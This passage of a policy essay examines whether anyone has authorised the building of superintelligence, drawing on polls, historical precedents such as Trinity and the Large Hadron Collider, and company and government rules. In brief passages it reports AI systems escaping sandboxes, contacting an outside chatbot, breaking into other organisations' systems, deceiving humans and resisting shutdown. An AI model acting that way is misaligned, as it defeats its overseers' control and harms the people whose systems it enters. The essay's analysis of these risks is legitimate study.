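Pollsters have since improved their questions by defining superintelligence and making people choose between policies. But many people still know little about the subject, and it is hard to say how they would answer if they knew more. Bryson Gillette tested respondents in 2025 on 16 things that AI might be able to do. Among the high scorers, 72% wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed until it was safe, compared with 49% of the low scorers. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) presents this gap as evidence that people who know more demand tighter safeguards.

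The poll can't show that more knowledge would turn people against superintelligence, because its knowledge test partly measured whether they already believed in the dangers. People scored points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, though they may have overrated themselves.

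Sponsors also choose which figures to publicise. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who wanted superintelligence as quickly as possible, so his 95% included the ambiguous group and about 11% who would have let companies develop it through normal business processes.

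The Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) claims that most Australians think AI's risks outweigh its benefits, but gives the figure as 46%. The Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a majority of 64%, up from 52% in 2024. Lowy offered only two answers, which may have pushed some undecided people into the majority.

Many people are undecided for good reasons. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5% of Americans expected the use of AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both. They could be right, but it is hard to tell from their answers how they would vote.

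### Worried people who carry on as normal

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 72% of Americans worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Rethink Priorities (2024) later asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within a century. An estimated 9% listed AI, compared with 58% who listed climate change. More people see a danger when the pollster brings it up. In October 2025, a quarter of Australians told Roy Morgan that AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years, up from a fifth in 2023.

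Warnings of extinction also do little to move people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people, in which extinction was the weakest theme and jobs and children were the strongest. Unemployment might therefore decide an election fought over AI. If the winner then restricted frontier AI to save jobs, the election result would be little evidence of how much risk of extinction voters would accept.

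It is also hard to vote against superintelligence. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll in which 57% of registered voters said AI's costs outweighed its benefits, but voters trusted neither party to handle the issues AI would create. Someone who wants AI slowed down may find no candidate who promises to do it, and may vote on another issue, such as hospital queues, without having changed her mind about AI.

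People's use of AI is even weaker evidence that they approve of it, because someone can consistently use AI tools and oppose superhuman AI. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll, 46% used AI tools at least weekly and 64% wanted superhuman AI banned or delayed, so at least a tenth of respondents were in both groups.

### What changes when people hear the arguments?

People may give a pollster a quick answer that they would revise after hearing both sides. In summer 2025 the University of Maryland gave 1,202 American adults briefings on a proposed treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, and arguments for and against it. Experts from both sides had checked the material. Afterwards 74% supported the treaty, compared with 81% in a 2024 survey. This drop doesn't measure the effect of the arguments, because it compares surveys from different years rather than the same people before and after the briefing.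 Still, a large majority supported banning one dangerous use of AI after reading arguments against the ban.

Some organisations have gone further and let people help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the results. In 2024 Belgium convened 60 randomly chosen citizens to advise on European AI policy. These people had more influence than a poll would have given them, but their advice was not binding and nobody asked their permission to build superintelligence.

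A discussion can also leave people less well informed if it is one-sided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard event at which Nate Soares argued for 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens human extinction, then took part in a conversation for about 35 more minutes. Among the 89 attendees surveyed both before and after the event, the median estimate afterwards was a 70% chance of extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. These people had chosen to attend, and Soares co-wrote the study. If they had heard Yann LeCun instead, their estimate might have been much lower. To give informed consent, the public would need to hear from both men.

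### Have people refused?

None of these results amounts to consent. Most respondents didn't want companies to build superintelligence under present conditions, and even if a large majority had been in favour, their answers wouldn't have given anyone permission to build it.

American polls don't measure what the other 96% of humanity thinks. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, but they asked about military AI, not superintelligence. They were surprised to find that people who saw greater risks in AI were more likely to support its military use. A worried public may therefore want its own side to have more AI, so worried people in other countries may not want what worried Americans want.

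The results aren't quite a refusal either, because no company has asked for consent. Many people who said no in 2025 also meant "not yet", since 34% would allow superhuman AI once developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. People who rank companies below scientists and regulators are unlikely to believe a company that says it has met that condition.

Polls are better at testing claims about what the public has accepted. In March 2026, 74% of Americans polled said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University, 2026). That makes it hard for a government or company to claim that the American public is content with current policy. Torres is also right that most Americans would reject superintelligence on current terms, although fewer than a third would rule it out forever.

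A patient who tells her surgeon "not until you've shown me that it's safe" hasn't refused the operation for good. But he can't use that as a defense if he operates the next morning without showing her anything.

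## How were earlier risks to whole populations authorised?

Pollsters can record that people want proof of safety first, but nobody has to act on the results. In the 1970s a group of residents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave scientists a similar answer, and it became law. Few populations have had that much say over a new danger. When American physicists worried in 1942 that an atomic bomb might kill everyone on Earth, hardly anyone outside their project knew.

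### Setting fire to the air

The physicist Edward Teller raised the worry that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would make more nuclei fuse, until the fire had spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run a chance of ending humanity (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*).

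Further calculations soon convinced Teller and the others that a runaway fire was impossible. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) concludes that they could not completely rule it out, because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The physicists exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test called Trinity.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. A fire can spread through the air only if fusion heats each new region faster than the region loses energy as radiation. They divided the loss by the gain and called the result the safety factor. Even when they assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily, the factor stayed above 1, falling to about 1.6 at temperatures that only a far larger bomb could produce. They wrote that their argument was complex and lacked satisfactory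 experimental foundations, which made further work "highly desirable".

Häggström compares this reservation with OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, but said further research was needed, and released it anyway. LA-602 dates from August 1946, thirteen months after the test, although Häggström writes as if the physicists had completed it beforehand. The later date hardly helps the physicists' case, because if the evidence was still incomplete in 1946, it was also incomplete when they ran the test. In the 1950s, measurements at Oak Ridge in Tennessee showed that nitrogen fuses less easily than LA-602 had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the data mattered.

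Two presidents approved the first atomic bomb test without giving it much attention. Archival records examined in *The President and the Atomic Bomb* (Anders, 1988) show that Franklin Roosevelt, at a meeting in December 1944, approved a progress report which said that a full-scale test would "probably be desirable". After Roosevelt died, Harry Truman heard about the project at a 45-minute briefing in April 1945 and raised no objection. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, described Truman's role as "one of noninterference". Anders mentions no discussion at either meeting of the risk that the test would set fire to the atmosphere.

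The public could not refuse the risks of the Trinity test, because the government kept the Manhattan Project secret. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, two press releases were ready before the test to help keep it secret. People in New Mexico also faced danger from fallout. The National Security Archive reports that the fallout drifted northeast, and that a radiation monitor wrote of the "danger of an immediate evacuation" before deciding against one.

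Ord credits the scientists with checking, but thinks they did so in poor conditions, because they couldn't seek outside review and wanted the bomb to work. He suggests that a separate team could have analysed the problem from scratch, and another could have argued against going ahead. Their later record supports him. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test was three times as powerful as predicted, because Los Alamos scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing to the explosion.

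AI companies have been much more open about the danger than the Manhattan Project was, but they too have gone ahead after checking their own work. Some of their supporters argue that a worse rival will otherwise build the technology first. Compton's rival was Nazi Germany, and he still thought losing to it was better than risking everyone's life. The comparison fails, however, because the physicists had one question about known particles, which they could largely answer by calculation and which experiments later settled. Nobody has a similar calculation for whether a superintelligent system would turn against us.

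### Black holes in court

The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, smashes protons together at very high energies. It belongs to CERN, a laboratory run by a group of mostly European governments. Before the collider started up in 2008, critics feared it might create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the Earth.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider kept changing. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate harmlessly, through a process that nobody had observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory behind that process questioned it, and CERN commissioned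 more work.

The new argument relied on cosmic rays, particles from space that hit the Earth with even more energy than the collider produces. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculate that cosmic rays have already carried out the equivalent of the collider's whole programme about 100,000 times on Earth without destroying it. But anything that cosmic rays create would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while the collider's products would be slower and might stay. The reviewers therefore also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole and have also survived. The review concluded that black holes from the collider present "no conceivable danger". Johnson, in an earlier article, *The Black Hole Case* (2009), considers this a stronger claim than those in the research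 behind it.

Johnson's main complaint is about who the reviewers were. CERN's management commissioned the report, and he says that all five reviewers worked in CERN's theory division. The title page places one of them at an institute in Moscow, which still leaves four of the five. Outsiders would have been hard to find, since CERN says that half the world's particle physicists come there for their research. In 2010 John Ellis, one of the reviewers, told a magazine that such reviews were "a foregone conclusion", although he thought people were entitled to expect CERN to show that its arguments were sound.

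Johnson shares Hansson's worry about expert error. He thinks the chance that experts are wrong is far greater than any tiny probability of disaster they calculate. For example, one of the magnets in CERN's collider burst during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed it as well.

Opponents sued in several countries and applied to the European Court of Human Rights, but failed to stop the Large Hadron Collider. CERN has immunity from national courts, and an American judge dismissed one case for lack of jurisdiction, without deciding whether the collider was safe. CERN's member governments had agreed to build it, and most of them answered to voters, so the collider had a better claim to democratic authority than the Trinity nuclear test. People in other countries had no such representation, though they too would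 have died if the critics had been right.

Cosmic rays have been striking stars for billions of years, and any astronomer can check that the stars are still there, so the reviewers' ties to CERN matter less than they might. AI companies also rely heavily on their own staff to judge whether their models are safe, but they can't offer outsiders similar evidence, because nobody has observed a planet that survived a superintelligence.

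### The board in Cambridge

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing DNA from one organism into another's. Some of them feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, perhaps cancer. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to suspend the most worrying experiments, and they did. The following February, about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the danger, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued rules along those lines for the research it funded.

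Asilomar showed that scientists could pause their own experiments before anyone had been hurt. But nearly everyone there was a scientist, so the people who wanted to do the experiments largely decided how much risk other people would bear. The pause was also easier to keep than one in AI would be, because most of the researchers worked at universities and depended on public grants, so they had less to lose by waiting than an AI company with billions invested.

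That summer Harvard planned a new laboratory for recombinant DNA experiments that required fairly strict containment. The mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and the city council called for a moratorium on such work while a board of residents looked into it. The board's members, none of whom did this kind of research, included a structural engineer, a nun who worked at a hospital and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Over several months they questioned scientists on both sides, and at one point had them argue the case as if before a jury.

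In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing the research under stricter conditions than the federal ones. Laboratories would have to monitor whether their organisms could survive and escape, for example, and a city committee would oversee the work. The council made the conditions law the next month. The board argued that the value of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to a risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it.

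The board's review was closer to informed permission than anything that happened with Trinity or the collider. The board learned the subject and was free to recommend a ban. It could judge whether the precautions were good enough without knowing the exact probability of disaster. Its decision was still authorisation rather than consent, since it bound residents who would have refused. It also left out the people of Boston, just across the river, though an escaped microbe could easily have reached them.

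A similar board could study frontier AI, and the Cambridge experience suggests that the subject would not be too technical for ordinary people. But the board's job would be harder. Biologists could work in sealed rooms and use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them. Nobody yet knows how to reliably contain an AI system more intelligent than the people guarding it, so the board might have no adequate safety conditions to set and could only approve or refuse the work outright.

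### Towns that can change their minds

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and several countries plan to bury it deep underground. Sweden and Finland let the local council refuse a repository. In the 1990s the Swedish nuclear industry's waste company investigated sites in the northern towns of Storuman and Malå. Residents of both voted no in referendums, and the company left. It later chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council approved the project by 38 votes to 7 in 2020. Swedish law allows the government to override a local refusal in exceptional cases, but Östhammar's approval made that unnecessary.

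In Finland, the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 in 2000 to accept a nuclear waste repository. Finnish law gives a council a veto over the government's decision in principle but not over the licences that follow, so Eurajoki could not withdraw its consent by a later vote. In Canada, by contrast, communities that volunteered to be studied from 2010 onwards could withdraw at any time until they signed a final agreement. In 2024 the organisation in charge chose a site in northwestern Ontario after both the township of Ignace and the Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation had agreed to go ahead. In South Bruce, the other candidate, only 51.2% of voters had been in favour.

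The United States tried to choose a site for a nuclear waste repository without the host state's consent. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain in Nevada the only site the government would study. Nevada's governor vetoed the choice in 2002, Congress overrode him, and about eight years later a new administration abandoned the project.

The towns that agreed, Eurajoki and Östhammar, were not typical, because they already had nuclear power stations and many residents knew the industry and worked in it. No one could ask the people who will live above the waste in ten thousand years, either. Still, unlike most people at risk from AI, these councils could refuse in a way the developer had to take seriously, and they had time to do so before anything irreversible happened.

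A nuclear waste company can accept a town's refusal because it can try another town, and the people who refused are then safer. The waste already exists and has to go somewhere, so each town decides only whether to host it. With superintelligence, people can still decide whether it should exist at all.

### A balloon over Kiruna

Solar geoengineering has the same global reach, and Häggström thinks it may be the closest comparison to AI in the literature. It has an explicit standard of consent in the Oxford Principles, which a group of British academics drafted in 2009. The standard is prior informed consent, but only "ideally" and "wherever possible", which is a large concession when the technology would affect everyone. Wong doubts that agreement can be voluntary if people cannot opt out.

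The best-known test of these ideas was SCoPEx, an experiment in which Harvard researchers wanted to release up to two kilograms of mineral dust from a balloon high in the atmosphere and measure how it behaved. They planned a first flight for June 2021 near Kiruna, in the far north of Sweden. According to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate*, this flight would have released nothing because it was only meant to check that the balloon worked.

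Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe. In February 2021 their representatives joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the researchers cancel the flight. The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences, and complained that nobody had consulted the Sámi or Swedish society at large. The council had no legal veto, but at the end of March Harvard and the Swedish Space Corporation jointly called off the 2021 flight, as the Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices* reports. Harvard abandoned the project in 2024, a decision the Saami Council welcomed.

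The balloon that was stopped would have released nothing. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) describes an even milder British plan, to pump a few dozen litres of water one kilometre up a hose. The researchers called it off themselves in the face of public controversy, citing concerns about patents and the lack of rules for geoengineering. But the objectors were mainly worried about what would come next. In C2G's *An interview with Sheila Jasanoff* (2022), Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar, points out that people hear a contradiction when scientists call a test only a first step and also deny that it leads anywhere. She accepts that a bad result could put people off the technology, but asks why anyone would run the test without meaning to go further.

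The objectors' success raises a problem, because nobody asked other people who might be affected whether the research should stop. Solar geoengineering might one day protect farmers in Malawi from drought, or might make their droughts worse. Under the all-affected principle, those farmers had as much right to a say as the Saami Council, which was heard because the balloon would have flown over Sámi land.

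AI companies also present each new model as one more step, and someone who fears the last step has good reason to object to an early one. Yet the balloon flight faced a stricter demand for permission than AI tests do, even though it would have harmed nobody and Anthropic's models broke into three other organisations' systems during testing.

### Which refusals worked?

| Project | Could anyone identify the people at risk? | Could they refuse? | Could anyone stop it once it had begun? |
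|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Yes: everyone | No, and most never knew | Not after the explosion |
| Large Hadron Collider | Yes: everyone | No, though some sued | The machine, but not a growing black hole |
| Recombinant DNA in Cambridge | Roughly | The city could, but its neighbours couldn't | The experiments, but perhaps not an escaped microbe |
| Nuclear waste in Finland, Sweden and Canada | Mostly, apart from future generations | Host communities could, up to a certain stage | Yes, though removing buried waste would be hard |
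| SCoPEx | Local people for the flight, everyone for the technology | Not formally, but objections worked | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Everyone for extinction, less clearly for lesser harms | They can refuse the products, but not the risk | Yes, until a system escapes or resists |

Trinity and the collider show that knowing exactly who is at risk doesn't give those people any power. The people at risk in those two cases were easier to identify than those in Cambridge, but had much less say.

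AI development offers more chances to stop than Trinity did, because companies build one model after another, but it is hard to know which chance to take. Stilgoe quotes David Collingridge's observation that a technology is easiest to control early, when too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are obvious, control has become slow and expensive. Towns that host nuclear waste partly avoid this dilemma because they can study a site for years before any waste arrives, whereas AI companies learn about a model's dangers largely by building it.

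The refusals that worked also came from places that a project needed, such as a laboratory's home city, a town with suitable rock or a launch site. AI companies need places too, for the enormous data centres where they train their models. But when the voters of Malå turned away nuclear waste, they kept the danger out of their town. If they turned away a data centre, the company could build it in another country, and a superintelligence trained there could still kill them.

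## What authorises frontier AI development today?

As of December 2026, no American law requires a company that already has a data centre to get anyone's permission before it trains a frontier model. A few public bodies can intervene once the model is ready for customers. Until then, the company's executives, directors and founders decide how much risk everyone else will face.

### Who decides inside the companies

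OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in isolation from the internet, then OpenAI's staff use it in their daily work, and finally customers get it. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The move to staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code.

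Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an advisory group of the company's own leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI also wants a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is under control, before it continues a major training run. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls this an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

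OpenAI showed that it can pause development in August 2026, when it announced that it had suspended some training of its newest model for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's highest category of hacking ability.

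A second pause followed on 20 September, when an AI agent in training found a gap in the network and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system caught this within 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These measures make an accident less likely, but the people who ordered the pauses also decided when to end them.

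Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026) explains how Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public divides control between its founders and a trust. The trustees, who are not allowed to own Anthropic stock directly, elect most of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders have 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by their company. Weinberg and Pau (2026) first reported the plan for extra votes in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, citing sources who said it would help protect the founders from shareholder pressure.

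That protection could be valuable if shareholders wanted to release a dangerous model and the founders didn't, but it would be just as effective if the founders were the ones who wanted to release it. The trustees could then try to replace the board, but nobody outside Anthropic chose them either. Anthropic picked the first trustees, and trustees elect their successors. Anthropic has announced that one of them is Ben Bernanke, who once ran the US Federal Reserve. Unlike his appointment to the Fed, his appointment as a trustee did not require Senate confirmation.

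### "No one"

The chief executives don't claim a mandate. On CBS's *60 Minutes* in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei answered. "Honestly, no one." He added that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counts AI companies among the dangers, though he finds this "somewhat awkward" to say as the head of one.

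In Tad Friend's New Yorker profile *Sam Altman's Manifest Destiny* (2016), Altman described a plan to let large parts of the world elect representatives to a new governance board. He said that if he were an outsider, he would ask, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" OpenAI never set up the board. TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* reports that in August 2026 Altman was still worried about a few powerful players controlling AI.

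OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked governments to take over some of the decisions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges them to act quickly and to help set the pace of development. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wants a transparent process, set out in law, through which the government could block unsafe releases. The companies deserve credit for these requests, but asking governments to create a system of authorisation doesn't authorise what the companies are already building.

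### Can a government say no?

A law on frontier AI can give a public body the power to refuse a model or only the right to be told about it, and the American states that have passed such laws have chosen the second. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois goes a little further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

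California officials have no power to stop a company's model, even if they read the company's framework and think it reckless. They do know what the company has promised and can penalise it for breaking the disclosure rules, but they know less about unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, covers models the company has deployed externally and only some of the risks from those it uses internally.

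The federal government has more power than its published policy suggests. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing powerful models. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic switched both off for every customer in response. The department withdrew its controls at the end of the month. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* describes the result as a fragile truce.

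The government had therefore used an export law to refuse a model. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the present arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The administration has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) objects that the order rests on broad executive discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

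An elected president has a better claim to decide for Americans than seven founders do. But voters can't judge how he uses a power whose rules are secret, and a company can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one. The tests are also narrower than the danger people are worried about. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, three agencies use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models should be reviewed. A model that was poor at hacking but very good at deceiving its overseers might never be reviewed.

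Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission about the most capable models and assess their risks, but they don't need its approval to release them. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. Under Article 93 it can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model after release, and it can fine those who ignore the request. These powers cover only the European market, so a company could withdraw its model from Europe and keep building a more dangerous one in Texas.

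China's government can block some chatbots before release. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment is largely about forbidden content, and the rules exempt research that doesn't reach the public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports a draft that would also control exports of 23 AI technologies. American states lack the power to block a release, but China's regulators hold it without a mandate from a competitive election.

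*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each let the US government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even the companies' own staff could use them, and could limit how fast a model's abilities grow. It would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start.

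| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Can a public body refuse a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | No, it can only be informed |
| US federal framework | Voluntary and unpublished | Officially no, but it has used export controls to do so |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, after release and only in Europe |
| China | Release rules in force, new export rules in draft | Yes, for public services and some exports |
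| The three bills in Congress | Not law | They would all allow it |

Most of these rules apply when a company releases a model, which may be too late. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research system that OpenAI had no plans to release. If a far more capable system escaped in the same way, even a regulator that could veto any release would have had no chance to do so. Of the rules in the table, only the SAFE AI Act would deal directly with this, by covering internal use and the growth of capabilities.

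### Lawful until someone forbids it

A company might argue that it needs no authorisation, because people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. A baker, for example, doesn't need government approval to invent a new kind of bread. The principle is a good one and has protected many useful inventions from people who disliked them.

But governments make exceptions for products that could kill large numbers of people. A company needs approval before it can fly passengers in a new airliner or open a nuclear power station. The freedom to act without approval also relies on making people pay for the harm they cause, which is impossible after an extinction.

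Congress has not given permission by staying silent either, because silence counts as agreement only after somebody has asked for objections. If Congress debated the MONITOR Act and voted it down, a company could fairly say that lawmakers had considered licensing and rejected it. That would still be an American decision about a risk to everyone, and the company's case would be weaker if it had lobbied against the bill.

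### A little at a time

OpenAI has long defended releasing models as it develops them. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman argued that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt and write rules. The alternative he had in mind was building in secret and then surprising everyone.

He was partly right. Few people worried about superintelligence before they had used a chatbot, and the state laws and the bills in Congress all came after ChatGPT. If companies had not released their models, the public would know much less about what it was being asked to accept.

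Society can use that knowledge to decide only if it can stop the next step. Every release also makes stopping harder, because it brings in money for a larger model and gives more businesses a reason to depend on the one released. The public sees only the models that companies choose to sell, so gradual release did nothing to prepare Hugging Face for a system that OpenAI never meant to release.

### Democracies must lead

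Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that democracies need powerful AI to resist autocracies. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, say that countries have a growing security interest in having the most capable systems. This argument is serious because a dictatorship with the only superintelligence might never lose power.

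The argument for building superintelligence before rivals do is about who should control it, and it assumes that somebody can. If nobody can control the system, people will die whether it was built in California or Beijing. The physicist Arthur Compton would have preferred even defeat by the Nazis to such a risk, and anyone who would take it to avoid losing to today's rivals should explain why.

The argument also supports government projects more than private ones. If national security requires a dangerous project, Congress can vote for it, fund it and supervise it, as it does with nuclear weapons. A private company doesn't gain democratic authority by being based in a democracy. Other democracies have even less influence. When Anthropic switched off its models in June, customers in France and Japan lost access because of a decision in Washington that their governments had no part in.

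### If we don't, someone else will

Developers' most common excuse is that if they stopped, somebody less careful would replace them. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI, likewise says that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier.

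The philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a rival who would pursue the research more eagerly. Someone who looks only at consequences will tell George to take the job. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be making the weapons.

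Even if only consequences matter, the excuse works less often than it seems. Suppose a careful company's system would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and its reckless rival's a 20% chance.

- If the rival is certain to build its system unless the careful company gets there first, the careful company halves the risk by going ahead.
- If there is only a 40% chance that the rival would build it, staying out leaves a risk of 8%, so going ahead makes things worse.
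- If both companies build their systems and the risks are independent, the total risk is 28%. The careful company has added to the danger instead of replacing it.

AI's history looks most like the last case. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted an alternative to OpenAI, and Elon Musk later founded xAI. Google is still building AI. These companies can't all be the most careful developer, and each new one gave the others another competitor to worry about.

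Replaceability can excuse someone who has good evidence that a worse replacement is ready, who actually displaces that replacement, and who is trying to end the situation that forces the choice. A company that supports binding limits on everyone, including itself, has a stronger claim to this excuse than one that opposes them. But the excuse fails if the others are going ahead only because they expect the company to do so. Similarly, if two people each pour a fatal dose of poison into the same glass, both are guilty, even though either dose alone would have killed the victim.

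A good excuse is still not permission. Suppose a careful surgeon operates on a woman who has refused surgery, because a careless surgeon is waiting to do the same. He may have spared her some pain, but she would have preferred him to keep the other surgeon away from her.

### Choosing in a race

An executive may sincerely want to slow down but find that she can't afford to. Suppose two companies can each pause or race. A company earns 50 if both pause, 60 if both race, 150 if it races alone and nothing if it pauses alone. Each company that races adds five percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, which each company counts as a loss of 1,000. After subtracting the expected loss, Company A can expect the following results.

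| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 50 | −50 |
| A races | 100 | −40 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and end up with −40, although both could have had 50. OpenAI's complaint about its September pause fits this pattern. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and wants shared rules so that cautious companies aren't left behind.

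This trap depends on how much of the harm a company counts. If A and B each cared more about other people's losses, and so treated a catastrophe as a loss of 3,000, each would do better to pause whatever the other did. If B raced, for example, A would get −150 by pausing and −240 by racing. A company that says competition forces it to race is therefore also revealing something about how it values other people's lives, unless it thinks its participation makes the race safer.

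Competition can also change how carefully people build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can neglect safety to go faster. Adding more teams, or more hostility between them, can increase the danger. Surprisingly, letting the teams know each other's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take a risk to catch up.

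A race also makes it harder to tell what anyone has agreed to. Suppose American and Chinese voters would each prefer that nobody built superintelligence, but each vote to accept a 10% risk because the other country would otherwise build it first. Unlike a patient's illness, which nobody chose, each country's yes vote is the reason the other has no better option. The votes might authorise each government to keep up with its rival, but they aren't evidence that people accepted the race itself. To learn that, somebody would have to ask voters in both countries whether they would stop if the other country did too.

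### The most optimistic company decides

Even if the companies were not competing and wanted only what was best for humanity, they could go wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In one of their examples, a group of scientists accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Each of them can publish alone, so the work will be published if even one of them thinks publication would do more good than harm.

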